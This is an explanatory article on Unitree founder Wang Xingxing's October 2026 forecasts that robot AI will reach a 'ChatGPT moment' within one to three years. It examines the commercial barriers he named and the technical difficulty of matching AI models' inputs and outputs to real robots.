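# Wang Xingxing on the barriers to commercial humanoid robots, October 2026

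## Who Wang Xingxing is and what he said in October 2026

Wang Xingxing is a Chinese engineer and entrepreneur, born in 1990, who founded the robot maker Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016 and still runs it. Unitree makes four-legged robots and humanoids (robots with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions), and by its own count it shipped more humanoids in 2025 than any other company. In October 2026 Wang said twice in public that AI for robots was close to a breakthrough, which he calls its "ChatGPT moment". In Shanghai on 12 October he said it could come within one to two years if progress is fast, and in Hangzhou on 22 October he said one to two years, or two to three. Both times he also described what still holds robots back, mainly their difficulty with unfamiliar objects and places.

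Counted from the Hangzhou speech, this forecast runs from October 2027 to October 2029, so it includes only about ten weeks of 2027. Headlines often shorten it to "2027" or "by 2027". The most direct source for that year is one sentence in Shanghai, where Wang said that GPT-7, a model he expects OpenAI to release in 2027, might solve the problem.

### Wang and his company

Wang built his first robot, a small two-legged one, as a first-year student in 2009, and later developed a four-legged robot as a postgraduate at Shanghai University. According to GeekPark's *宇树10周年，王兴兴：我劝你相信AI* (2026), he told the Hangzhou audience that he had also written a student essay arguing that neural networks become more capable as they grow. He reasoned that people have bigger brains than chickens, dogs or pigs, and are cleverer. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 prompted Unitree to enter the humanoid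 business in 2023. GeekPark's writer found this story sincere but selective, because it presents a hardware engineer's career as if it had always been heading towards AI.

Unitree became known for its four-legged robots. Its prospectus says it has shipped more than 33,000 of them in total, nearly 60% of the world market, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). The prospectus also lists shipments of more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, a 32.4% share. Revenue from humanoids overtook revenue from four-legged robots that year, at about 870 million yuan against 700 million.

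The best-known of the humanoids is the G1, a small model that Unitree launched in May 2024. Wang said in Hangzhou that between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s had come off the production line, and he called the model the best-selling humanoid in the world. Those figures come from a Southern Metropolis Daily report that Rizhao News republished as *宇树科技王兴兴：行业竞争惨烈，害怕浪费每一天* (2026). The range is wide, and it refers to robots built, which may differ from the number sold.

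On 19 August 2026 Unitree listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Xinhua described the company as the first humanoid maker on China's domestic share market. Wang, who is Unitree's chairman, general manager and chief technology officer, now runs a listed company, so investors hear his forecasts too.

Unitree is known mainly for robots that run, box, do somersaults and perform martial arts on national television. Hu Shujuan (2026), in *王兴兴十天两次谈“尽可能相信AI”，宇树加速补具身“大脑”*, a report for the financial outlet Yicai, wrote that most people had seen the company as strong in hardware and motion control and comparatively weak in the models that decide what a robot should do. Unitree released its first such model in September 2025 and has since earmarked part of the money from the listing for more. GeekPark quotes Wang as saying in Hangzhou that it would not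 be realistic for a young company to build the same models as the world's leading AI laboratories, and that Unitree would develop its own while also working with theirs. His October forecast is therefore largely about other companies' products.

### The terms

Wang and the reporters who cover him use the terms *embodied AI* and *physical AI*. Embodied AI perceives and acts through a physical body, such as a robot. Physical AI is the industry's wider term for AI that works in the physical world, including in robots, vehicles and industrial machinery. Wang uses it more narrowly, to mean AI that can interact reliably with the real world and operate actual robots to complete real tasks, according to China.com's *王兴兴：全世界对AI信仰还不够 呼吁加大AI信任与投入* (2026). In his forecast, the two terms mean much the same thing.

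A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. One example is GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind much of Wang's optimism. OpenAI did not build it to control robots, but Unitree's engineers have been connecting it to robots to see what happens.

Two other kinds of model are used more directly in controlling robots. If someone tells a robot to put a cup away in a kitchen it has never entered, a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes in the camera images and the spoken instruction and produces arm and hand movements. A *world model* predicts how the scene will change, such as the cup tipping if the fingers close too high, so that the robot can choose the action with the best expected result. Unitree works on both and calls its version of the world model a World-Model-Action architecture. In August 2025 Wang argued that VLA models lacked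 enough good data on contact with the real world and that world models looked more promising. He says people attacked him for this view at the time.

*Manipulation* means handling objects, such as grasping a cup, placing it on a shelf, inserting a plug or assembling parts. *Generalization* means succeeding with objects, tasks and places that were not in the training data. A robot that has practised with one cup in one kitchen shows generalization only if it can handle a different cup in a different kitchen. Wang returned to generalization at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation business summit in November 2026. China.com's *王兴兴谈机器人产业如何走得更远 泛化能力成关键* (2026) reports that he called it one of the biggest challenges and described the goal as a robot that works in different settings without retraining.

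### What Wang means by a "ChatGPT moment"

In business, people use "ChatGPT moment" loosely to describe a new technology's effect on the public. In July, China Daily (2026) explained it as a metaphor for a sudden breakthrough that takes a new technology beyond niche circles and lets ordinary people feel its practical value. The phrase follows "iPhone moment", which Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang applied to ChatGPT in 2023 (China Daily, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*, 2026).

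Wang's version of the "ChatGPT moment" is based on performance. At the Hongqiao International Economic Forum in Shanghai on 5 November 2025, he said it will come when a humanoid can carry out about 80% of the tasks it is given in speech or writing, even in an unfamiliar real-world setting, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025). Chinese coverage from October 2026 gives a fuller form with a second 80% figure. Nie Yinghao (2026), in *王兴兴最新发声：具身智能的技术临界点将在一两年内到来*, describes it as a standard Wang had proposed earlier, in which a robot given only spoken instructions completes 80% of its tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. Hu's report on the Hangzhou speech gives the same two figures but also allows text instructions.

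The version of the target now in circulation has a second 80%, which makes it easier to reach. A robot could meet it by completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places and failing at everything in the rest, for an overall success rate of 64%. If the target had only one 80% figure, and that figure were an average over all unfamiliar places, the overall rate would have to be 80%.

Neither version, as reported, specifies which tasks count, how many attempts the robot gets, how long it may take or whether a person may step in. It is also unclear whether "80% of tasks" means four in five kinds of task or four in five attempts. A robot that does four chores perfectly but can never do the fifth is very different from one that can do every chore but fails one time in five. Wang probably does not intend that much precision, and the 80% looks like a rule of thumb for "most". In July 2026, according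 to Ren Ziwei's *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望两三年内到来* (2026), he told a conference in Xi'an that robots would be able to work directly in "most" unfamiliar settings. A month later, CNA's *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment', says Unitree CEO* (2026) gave his threshold as "most tasks".

### Shanghai, 12 October

Wang made the first of his two October statements at the China International Industry Fair, a large annual trade show that opened in Shanghai on 12 October. According to The Paper's *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大的错是不够相信AI* (2026), he gave his time frame during a panel discussion at the opening ceremony, in reply to a question from the moderator.

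Huang Xinyi (2026), in *宇树王兴兴，最新发声*, quotes the answer at length. Wang says that AI is progressing quickly, with a big update every month or two, and that Unitree had tried GPT-6 on various robots with good results. His personal feeling is that the tipping point will arrive fairly soon, possibly even within one or two years if things go fast, because GPT-7 comes out next year and may "punch through" (打穿, *dachuan*) the problem of embodied AI. Unitree and its competitors are running pilot projects in factories, but he says large-scale use still needs better generalization and efficiency. He thinks those problems will very possibly be solved in "the next few years".

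Wang gave two timelines. He said a technical tipping point could come in one or two years "if fast", and he gave a longer, vaguer timeline for large-scale use. Nie reports that Wang expected commercial services to move faster than industry, with homes coming later than either.

Some coverage made the remark about GPT-7 sound more certain than it does in Hu's report on the panel. That report, *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (2026), says that if GPT-7 comes out next year, it may punch through the problem. China Daily's English article describes GPT-7 as "due out next year" and says that it might "completely solve" the current bottlenecks. A day after the panel, TechRadar's headline, *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, turned a guess about another company's release schedule into a date. The article gives the one-to-two-year range further down, but people repeat the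 headline.

### Hangzhou, 22 October

Ten days later, Wang gave a prepared speech at the 2026 World Physical AI Conference and Unitree Partner Ecosystem Conference, held at the Hangzhou International Expo Center. This was a single event, though some reports use only one half of the name. Qiu Xiaofen (2026), in *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天*, a report for the technology outlet 36Kr, notes that Wang's company, Unitree, organised the event and that it was the company's first partner conference in its ten years of existence. Unitree also used it to recruit start-ups to build on its robots.

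The speech, titled "Believe, believe in AI as much as possible" (《相信，尽可能相信AI》), lasted 36 minutes by GeekPark's count. Wang discussed Unitree's products only at the beginning and end. In the long middle part, he argued that almost everyone, himself included, still underrates AI. He pointed to what it had already done in mathematics, video and software reverse-engineering. He also said GPT-6 Astra had controlled a robot in a painting test without training for the task. In his view, such models had more or less solved planning and navigation, but manipulation remained unsolved.

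The record of the speech consists of reporters' accounts, chiefly those of Hu, Qiu, GeekPark and Southern Metropolis Daily. All of them mix quotation with summary, and none is a transcript. China Daily's article quotes the Shanghai remarks, although its publication date, 23 October, could suggest a different speech.

The four accounts all give a range of one to two years, or two to three, but they differ on what is supposed to happen by then. Southern Metropolis Daily quotes the range directly after Wang's remark that physical AI shows the first signs of being "punched through", and Yicai's *王兴兴再谈“AI信仰”* (2026), a short item published the same day, has the same wording. GeekPark applies the range to the ChatGPT moment. The quotation in Hu's longer report is milder and vaguer: AI companies will pay more and more attention to robots, and within one to two years, or two to three, everyone will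 see "more progress". Wang probably tied the range to a breakthrough in physical AI, since two separate accounts report it that way. GeekPark equates this breakthrough with the 80% threshold, which is a natural interpretation but not an established fact.

Qiu's text gives a range of one to three years, but the headline above it says "the next two or three years", the slow end of that range. TechRadar's headline instead used the fast end of the Shanghai range.

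GeekPark quotes Wang as saying in Hangzhou that if things go fast, any Unitree robot might be able to tidy a room in an unfamiliar home "next year" (2027) when told to in one sentence. Qiu reports the same idea as a hope for the end of 2026 or for 2027. The idea fits poorly with Wang's ranking in Shanghai, which put homes last, and tidying one room is much less than doing most tasks in most places.

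In the same speech, he also said that a new technology usually takes five to ten years to go from the first breakthrough to everyday use.

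## The commercial barriers Wang named

Wang described several obstacles that a better AI model would not remove by itself: the five-to-ten-year delay, factory pilots that are not ready to expand, and limits on how many robots the industry can build and on supplies of chips, energy and minerals. Unitree is trying to address part of this with a programme called Yuchuang (宇创计划), which recruits other companies to turn its robots into products that customers will pay for.

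### Factory pilots

Unitree began working with car factories in 2024. Wang described this work most fully in a speech at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. Chen Yuelin (2026) edited the speech for the technology site Leiphone as *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲*. Wang said Unitree was also running simple tests in its own factory, and that most of its AI staff were trying to get robots to do useful work in factories or homes.

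Wang gave two reasons why robots have not spread further. They can do some simple assembly, but more slowly than people. Engineers also have to retrain them for each new task, so every deployment takes a long time. He wants to improve generalization before expanding. He made the same point more briefly in his October remarks in Shanghai about generalization and efficiency.

"Efficiency" here covers two costs. A slow robot costs its owner money every hour because it does less than the worker it replaces, and retraining costs money every time the job changes. Suppose retraining takes two weeks. That matters little in a factory that runs the same task for three years, but a factory that changes its products every month loses about half of the robot's working time. Retraining therefore weakens the main reason for buying a humanoid, because factories that change products often have the most need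 for a general-purpose robot. A plant with one fixed task can often buy a conventional robot arm instead.

Better generalization would reduce the retraining but not necessarily make the robots faster. In August Wang described a robot that tidies a meeting room, using one model to switch between seven or eight tasks. He said it still moved rather slowly because the model handles everything from camera image to movement and has to compute each step as it goes. Unitree had also collected most of the training data in one meeting room, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well the robot would work in another.

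### The five-to-ten-year delay

In Hangzhou, Wang brought up the delay to explain why most people notice little change in their own lives even though AI is advancing so fast. Qiu reports that he used the internet as an example, saying the dot-com bubble came around 2000 but online shopping and similar services became common only around 2010. Jiedian AI's column *王兴兴：尽可能相信AI，我真的很害怕浪费每一天* (2026) gives the same range of five to ten years and connects it with advances inside the leading AI laboratories.

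Wang was talking about AI in general, and neither account reports that he applied the figure to robots. If it does apply to them, a breakthrough between October 2027 and October 2029 would lead to everyday use between late 2032 and late 2039.

The internet example is loose. The stock-market bubble peaked in 2000, but the web had been open to the public since the early 1990s. Counted from then, the delay is closer to twenty years than ten. ChatGPT is a counterexample, since people took it up within months. They already owned the computers and phones they needed.

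Robots are harder to spread than either because each machine has to be built, delivered and repaired. A humanoid can also hurt someone if it falls over, so buyers have more to check before they let it near staff or children. Online shopping is the better comparison in one way, because it depended on warehouses, couriers and payment systems that took years to build.

Software updates could shorten the delay for robots that people already own. If a new model could run on a G1, Unitree might be able to send it to every G1 in use. Wang seems to assume something like this when he hopes that any Unitree robot could soon tidy an unfamiliar room. But even by his upper figure there are only 20,000 of these machines, and the vast majority of homes and businesses have no robot to update. Companies would still have to manufacture robots for them, so five years from breakthrough to everyday use would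 be quick.

### Ten million robots a year

Unitree makes several tens of thousands of robots a year, along with several hundred thousand joint motors and modules. Wang gave these figures in Hangzhou and said this output was far from enough for wide use, according to Hu's follow-up article, *宇树不止卖机器人本体* (2026). If many factories, shopping centres and homes each had a robot, he said, annual output might have to reach at least ten million.

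That is an estimate of what wide use would require, with no date. Qiu presents it as the capacity the whole robot industry will need, so it is not a sales target for Unitree.

If "several tens of thousands" means 30,000, output would have to grow 333-fold to reach ten million. If it doubled every year from 2026, it would reach 7.68 million in 2034 and pass ten million in the ninth year, 2035, at 15.36 million. The table shows how long it would take at other steady growth rates, and from a higher starting point.

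| Annual growth | Years to ten million, from 30,000 | Years to ten million, from 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.3 | 13.1 |
| 100% (doubling) | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 200% (tripling) | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The starting point matters much less than the growth rate. Starting from 30,000, output would have to multiply by about 3.2 every year to get there in five years.

These figures mix humanoids with four-legged robots and start from one company's output. Unitree's prospectus figures for 2025 imply a total of about 17,000 humanoids from all makers worldwide, which would also pass ten million in 2035 if it doubled every year. So wide use in the mid-2030s is compatible with Wang's five-to-ten-year delay, but only if the industry keeps doubling every year for nine or ten years. Suppliers would also have to keep up. Wang's rounded figures imply roughly ten joint motors per robot, so making ten million robots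 a year would take about 100 million motors. Humanoids would generally need more, because they have more joints than four-legged machines.

It is less clear that manufacturing is holding robots back today. Carmakers already build far more than ten million vehicles a year, so that volume is not unusual for a complicated machine. Companies expand their factories when they have orders, and few customers will order a robot that works more slowly than a person and needs retraining for each job. Production would probably become the limit only after the models improved.

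Wang has a business reason to stress production. GeekPark's writer argues that if companies such as OpenAI and Google supply ever cheaper robot "brains", the winners in robotics will be the companies that build reliable bodies most cheaply and in the largest numbers, which is what Unitree does best. JPMorgan analysts see the same shift as a threat. They wrote in a research note, cited by Southern Metropolis Daily, that value in the humanoid business is moving from the body to the brain, and that Unitree must prove it can create value there too. Both views could be right for a while, but Wang's ranking of the barriers fits the GeekPark writer's view much better.

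Manufacturing was one of four priorities Wang listed in Hangzhou. The other three, in Hu's account, were physical AI models, very large computing centres, and the production of processors and memory chips. Qiu also reports that Wang expects five resources to matter most in the future: data, computing power, chip capacity, energy and minerals.

Robots need computing power during operation as well as during model training. In one system Wang described in August, a spoken command goes to a remote data centre, where AI generates a movement and checks it before sending it back to the robot. Chen's text records that this takes several seconds. Ten million robots working this way would need a lot of computing capacity and electricity all day. Models that run on the robot itself would reduce that load but would need more chips in each machine. This is the least developed part of Wang's argument.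 He does not seem to have put numbers on any of it, so it is hard to tell which resource he thinks would run short first.

### Which customers come first

Wang expects commercial services to adopt robots sooner than homes or factories, according to STAR Market Daily's report on his Hangzhou speech, *王兴兴：物理AI已看到被击穿的迹象* (2026). In Shanghai ten days earlier, according to The Paper, he grouped industry with services for businesses and put both ahead of homes. The two accounts are consistent if commercial services come first and industry second, which is the order Nie reported from Shanghai. The Hangzhou report does not rank industry against homes.

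The exhibition at the Hangzhou conference suggests why services might lead. GeekPark's writer found that guiding and entertaining visitors were probably the largest uses for both humanoids and four-legged robots, with G1s in cowboy hats and robot dogs dressed as pandas and dinosaurs. Robots were also in use for security patrols. An exhibitor who adapts robot dogs for this work said they could already replace people on night patrol in housing estates and business parks, with a human operator taking over remotely in an emergency. None of these jobs requires much dexterity. A pause of a few seconds also matters less when guiding visitors than on an assembly line, where it can hold up everyone after the robot.

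Jiedian AI disagrees with this order. It thinks manufacturing and warehouses are more likely to become profitable first, because their layouts and tasks are more regular, though it also puts homes last. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as adoption, since robots can appear in shopping centres and shows while doing very little of the labour people usually have in mind for humanoids.

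People often ask Unitree why its robots always perform instead of working. Wang answered this in Hangzhou in a conversation with Yao Ming, the retired basketball player. Qiu reports that Wang compared boxing and ball games to human exercise, which builds the stability and precision that later work will need. Wang said a robot that cannot walk or run properly has no chance of doing a job. He added that fighting is a good test of reliability because it involves collisions and falls, and that its complicated movements demand a lot from the software that controls the body.

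This defence is fair for the legs and body, since a robot that breaks when it falls is no use in a warehouse. But boxing does not teach a robot to pick up a part and fit it into another, and Wang says manipulation is the unsolved problem. He also said in his August speech that most of Unitree's usual demonstrations used movements that engineers had trained in advance, whereas useful work in unfamiliar places requires the robot to handle situations nobody prepared it for. A simpler reason for the performances is that entertainment is already one of the main uses of these robots.

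### The Yuchuang programme

Yuchuang is open to companies and to teams with a clear business idea. Unitree is looking for makers of industry applications, developer tools, simulation and data platforms, robot parts and AI models, as well as firms that can sell robots abroad. In return, it offers partners investment, robots, development tools, help with engineering and mass production, and introductions to places where they can use the robots.

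Reports differ on when the programme began. Qiu writes that Unitree formally launched it at the October conference, and Hu also treats it as an announcement made there. Southern Metropolis Daily dates it to mid-September, as does Yang Jiyun (2026) in *宇树杀入VC*, an article for the investment news service PEdaily. The September date is almost certainly right. The conference was the programme's big public presentation, but Wang said there that it had been running for more than a month and had already collected over 200 projects.

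The 200 projects Unitree has collected are proposals, and the reports do not say how many it has accepted. They are separate from the more than 200 companies it plans to "incubate" over five years. Hu expects "cooperation" over five years to reach several billion yuan, but Unitree may not invest that much itself.

Two participants described the arrangement anonymously to Southern Metropolis Daily. One works for a company that develops industrial applications. Unitree had given the company free robots and asked it to make them perform certain actions in parcel sorting, machine loading and unloading, and spraying. The employee compared these tasks to exam questions and hoped that being a partner would bring a discount if the company bought robots later. The other participant said robot makers were recruiting teams the way internet companies used to. A firm with customers or development skills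 could simply build on Unitree's robots, or Unitree could buy a stake in the firm to tie their interests more closely.

All three exam questions involve handling objects or using tools, where the robots are still weak. Unitree seems to have a fair idea of which factory jobs are worth trying, and it wants outside engineers to help find out whether its robots can do them. Unitree pays for the free robots, while the partner pays for much of the development and takes the risk that no customer will want the result. Qiu says Unitree is building a network of partners to put robots into practical use instead of entering those markets itself. However, many of Unitree's AI staff work on factory and household tasks, which suggests it hasn't stopped trying to develop these uses itself.

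Working this way makes sense because a robot maker cannot know the details of every warehouse, school and power station, and its partners may already have customers there. Hu met a visitor from Guangdong whose company supplies software and equipment to factories. Several of its clients had recently asked for better monitoring, so it was comparing robot dogs that could patrol their sites. Starting with a customer's problem in this way is more promising than looking for something a robot might do.

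Other robot makers are doing the same. AgiBot has announced a partner plan worth more than two billion yuan over five years, and Galaxea has one worth a billion, run with the investment firm Cathay Capital. Unitree's programme is partly a search for uses, but some people in the industry told Hu that such plans are also meant to secure a strong position early, as Nvidia did by getting developers used to its products. Companies that build their software around Unitree's robots will find it harder to switch to a rival's.

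Unitree has since expanded the effort, announcing a plan on 28 October with the venture capital firm Sequoia China to invest in young robotics and other technology companies. Yang notes that the two had not disclosed how much money was involved or how they would make decisions, and describes the plan as more of a framework for now. Sequoia China first backed Unitree in 2019, when the company was nearly out of money. According to Yang, Wang travelled to Beijing for that pitch with a robot dog that could run and jump but had no other obvious purpose.

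At the end of November Unitree opened a south-western branch of Yuchuang in Chengdu, at an event that drew more than 400 representatives of partner companies. National Business Daily's *宇树科技全国合作伙伴生态大会在蓉举行* (2026) lists the first fields in which partners signed agreements: public safety, education and training, tourism shows, and industrial inspection. Local government is helping to create the market, with the city's Jinjiang district putting 188 million yuan from a special bond towards a training ground for robots in policing, emergency response and firefighting. The article reads much like publicity for the event and gives no order values, so it doesn't show how much private customers are willing to pay.

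The fields covered by the signed agreements are close to what the robots could already do at the Hangzhou exhibition. They do not include sorting, machine loading or spraying, although these were among the tasks Unitree had set its partners. In October, as its share price rose sharply, Unitree warned investors that humanoids were at an early commercial stage and that demand for them was still uncertain, according to Jiedian AI.

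## The gap between an AI model and a real robot

Wang says robots are still poor at handling objects because it is hard to match an AI model's inputs and outputs to the real robot. In Hangzhou he called this the core challenge, according to Yicai's *宇树科技王兴兴：AI模型的输入输出和真实机器人的对齐是具身智能迈过ChatGPT时刻最核心挑战* (2026). His term for this matching is "alignment" (对齐, *duiqi*). AI safety researchers use the same word for making an AI's goals agree with human values, so *model-robot alignment* is a clearer name for what Wang means.

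At the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai on 5 November 2026, Wang said that even models that plan and navigate well run into input and output errors on a real robot, according to ifeng's *王兴兴谈物理AI最大瓶颈，称未来1至2年或可解决* (2026). *Input error* is the difference between what the sensors measure and the true state of the robot and its surroundings. *Output error* is the difference between the movement a model commands and the movement the robot makes.

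In August he had said that a language model's input and output are "lossless" because it works in digital codes, whereas a robot loses something every time, according to NetEase's transcript of the speech. The comparison is fair but limited. A chatbot's chosen word appears on the screen exactly as selected, but a robot told to bend its elbow by 30 degrees may bend it by 29.8. The next camera image then shows the result of that imperfect movement, so the error carries over into the next step.

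### One reach, step by step

Suppose someone asks a robot to pick up a cup from a table.

1. **The camera measures.** It records colour and distance. Glare, poor light or the robot's own arm can spoil the image, and the camera may point in a slightly different direction from the one recorded in the software. Input error starts here.
2. **The model estimates the cup's position.** Software finds the cup in the image and converts its position into the robot's own coordinates. A wrong record of the camera's angle shifts the cup. Sensors in the joints give the position of the hand, and they can be wrong too.
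3. **The model plans and issues a command.** It chooses a grasp and sends target angles to the joints. By now the measurement is some milliseconds old.
4. **The motors move.** Gears have some play, motors respond late and the arm bends under its own weight, so the hand stops near the commanded position but not exactly there. This is output error.
5. **The fingers touch the cup.** What happens next depends on friction, stiffness and weight, which a camera can barely measure.
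6. **The robot corrects.** It compares the result with the target and adjusts.

The last step can remove much of the output error if the sensors are right, but it cannot remove an input error that affects the comparison itself. *OmniCalib* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by staff of the robot maker AgiBot, showed this in a simulated test in which a robot had to place its feet on targets. The researchers gave the leg joints false zero points, mostly off by one to two degrees. The feet typically ended up 25 to 29 mm from their targets, but the error calculated from the robot's own joint readings was only about 2.7 mm. Correcting the zero points reduced the true error to 2.8 mm.

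### Adding up the errors

A small angular error shifts a target by roughly the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle, and a delay shifts it by the speed multiplied by the length of the delay. The table applies both formulas to a reach, using plausible but invented values.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Shift at the hand or target |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 0.5 degrees, target 0.6 m away | 5.2 mm |
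| Joint angle | 0.1 degrees at the shoulder, arm 0.7 m long | 1.2 mm |
| Delay | 50 milliseconds at 10 cm per second | 5.0 mm |
| All three in the same direction | | 11.5 mm |
| All three independent | | 7.3 mm |

The last row combines the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual method for independent errors. Delay matters only if something moves in the meantime. If the cup is standing still, delay matters mostly when the robot has to react, because the hand travels another 5 mm after touching something before it can stop. Slowing the hand to 1 cm per second cuts that distance to 0.5 mm and the combined error to 5.4 mm. This is one reason robots doing delicate work move slowly. Slowing the hand further would hardly help, because the camera error stays the same.

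Measurements on real humanoids suggest that these values understate the errors. On one AgiBot A3 Ultra, Lu and colleagues estimated that the chest camera was 9.8 mm and 0.93 degrees away from its position in the design drawings. The angular error alone would shift the estimated position of a target 0.6 m away by 9.7 mm. In *HERO*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the hand position calculated from an unmodified Unitree G1's joint angles was off by 1.3 cm on average, about ten times the joint error in the table. The calculation covers every joint from the waist to the wrist, and parts of a low-cost robot also flex.

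### A cup and a connector

A hand that opens to 10 cm around a cup 8 cm wide has 1 cm to spare on each side. The combined error of 7.3 mm is within that margin, but the worst case of 11.5 mm makes a finger hit the side of the cup.

In simple household grasping, a real robot can tolerate even larger errors, of a few centimetres. Dong and colleagues built a controller that brought the G1's hand to within 2.4 cm of its target on average. With this controller, the robot picked up everyday objects such as a drink can, an apple and a soap bottle in 54 of 60 trials. With an earlier controller, whose average error was 13.4 cm, it succeeded in only 10 of 60. The three-fingered hand probably compensates by pulling a slightly off-centre object in as it closes.

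A connector tolerates much less error. If a plug has 0.5 mm of clearance in its socket, an error of 7.3 mm is about fifteen times the gap. Bevelled edges and a little give in the wrist help guide the plug in, but only once its tip is at the opening. Industrial parts can have clearances of only a few hundredths of a millimetre.

### Why planning and navigation cope better

The plan "go to the kitchen, open the cupboard, take out the cup" does not change if the cup is 7 mm further to the left. Navigation also has wide margins. A robot 50 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway, and it can keep correcting its course as it walks. This tolerance depends on speed. Yicai reported that Wu Jianjun, who runs the communications company Zijin Xingyu, told a panel in July that a delay of 100 milliseconds could mean a spatial error of 20 to 30 cm. That implies a speed of two to three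 metres per second, which is typical of a running robot or a slow vehicle rather than a hand reaching for a cup.

Wang places the difficulty at the end of the movement. In August he said that robots usually get the general direction right when they move, assemble or carry something, but cannot match the real world over "the last few centimetres or even millimetres". A robot nearly grasps an object but fails to correct the final error or respond properly to touch, and the success rate collapses. Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* (2026) gives a similar account. At Hongqiao in November he again said that grasping and assembly suffer most.

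When a robot touches something, small position errors can produce large forces. An arm pressing against an object behaves roughly like a spring, so the force equals its stiffness multiplied by the remaining distance to its target. If the arm has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre and its target lies 5 mm inside a solid surface, it pushes with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg. At half a newton per millimetre it pushes with only 2.5 newtons, but an arm that soft may not be able to push a tight plug all the way in. Contact also changes the scene. A robot that misses a doorway by a centimetre can step back and try again, but if it knocks over a cup, the cup is no longer where it was for the next attempt.

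Wang's account also helps to explain why robots do so well in familiar settings. He said in August that success can approach 100% in a fixed setting after enough training, but drops sharply when the object or the surroundings change slightly. Dong and colleagues note that robots trained by imitation can work despite inaccurate control, because the model learns to compensate for it. If a half-degree camera error makes a cup 0.6 m away appear about 5 mm too far left, the training movements already include the right adjustment. If the cup is then moved to 1 m away, the same camera error shifts its apparent position by 8.7 mm, and the learned adjustment is too small. Measurement error is probably only part of the explanation, though. A model trained on too few kinds of cup could choose a bad grasp even with perfect sensors.

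### Calibration and faster control

The most direct remedy is to measure the robot and correct the software's record of it. Engineers traditionally do this with printed patterns, laser trackers or motion-capture cameras, which are hard to take to every customer. Lu and colleagues instead used the robot's own cameras and ordinary movements. When they shifted the zero points of all 14 arm joints by up to 0.58 degrees, their method recovered each shift to within 0.006 degrees.

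Their camera result is less reassuring. A second method, using printed markers, put the chest camera 7.15 mm and 1.0 degree away from where the first method had put it, so at least one estimate must be wrong by several millimetres. The disagreement is nearly as large as the correction, though Lu and colleagues treat it as a consistency check. All the results come from a single robot, and wear or a replacement part can undo a calibration.

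Dong and colleagues reduced the G1's hand-position error from 1.3 cm to 0.5 cm by training a small neural network to predict it. They needed a motion-capture room and three hours of recordings. Conventional calibration did almost as well, at 0.58 cm, so most of the error seems to come from wrong measurements of the robot's geometry. The remaining 5 mm is ten times the clearance of the connector above. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) similarly reports that better modelling and calibration can often reduce geometric mismatches between simulated and real robots, while delay, friction, play in the gears and contact are harder to deal with.

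Faster control reduces the errors caused by delay. The control loop in *Dex-X* (2026), a system for robot hands, runs 30 times a second, or about once every 33 milliseconds. Each step needs about 12 milliseconds: 5 to take a depth image, 2 to calculate the arm's position, 3 to run the model and 2 to send commands. A hand moving at 10 cm per second still travels 3.3 mm between steps. The cloud system Wang described in August has a delay of several seconds, so it could not make corrections this quickly.

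Engineers therefore often have a slower model send commands to a much faster and simpler controller. This helps the robot carry them out, but it will carry out a wrong command just as accurately. Cameras don't always capture what the model needs to choose the right command. Dong and colleagues found that the G1's camera could lose sight of the object when the robot bent and reached.

Another approach is to make each real motor behave like the idealised one in the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) describes a controller that does this, so that a model trained in simulation produces the movement it commands. The controller works only if the motor is fast and strong enough to match the idealised one.

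### Touch, and training in simulation

Touch can help when cameras and calibration are not accurate enough, because force on the fingertips shows that a plug is pressing against the rim of a hole. Learning how to respond is difficult, since trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things. Researchers therefore often train in simulation. They randomly vary friction, position and sensor noise, hoping that real conditions will fall within the simulated range.

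Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *InsertAnything*. They trained models entirely in simulation to put pegs into holes of five shapes, then ran them on a real robot arm with no further training. Each model received the position of the fingertips relative to the hole and the force on them, and output small movements 15 times a second. A simpler controller, running 1,000 times a second, carried out these movements while letting the arm give a little on contact. In training, the simulator often gave a slightly wrong position for the hole, and in some runs it switched off the force reading.

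An existing method rewarded overall progress towards the bottom of the hole, which encouraged the model to push down before it had lined up the peg. With a hexagonal peg, the model almost never succeeded when it aimed straight for the bottom. Ma and colleagues also changed the reward, making the amount given for moving down depend on how well the peg was aligned. The success rate in simulation then reached 98.2%.

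The table gives results from the real arm, all with a clearance of 0.02 mm.

| Test | With force sensing | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes, no added position error | 75 of 80 | 45 of 80 |
| Hexagon, hole reported 0–2 mm from its true place | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Hexagon, hole reported 2–3 mm from its true place | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

The first row is strong evidence that force sensing helps. The last is weaker, because a difference of four successes in fifteen could be luck. The rows are also hard to compare. Without force sensing, only 10 of 20 hexagon trials succeeded with no added error, fewer than when the reported position was wrong. The starting conditions may have differed, since Ma and colleagues mention randomising the peg's initial position and rotation only for the first test.

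Touch made the most difference with unfamiliar shapes. In simulation, a model trained on round holes succeeded 75.3% of the time on L-shaped ones. When Ma and colleagues set its force readings to zero, its success rate on L-shaped holes fell to 40.6%, but its rate on round holes barely changed. So better sensing may improve generalization as well as precision, as one would expect if Wang is right.

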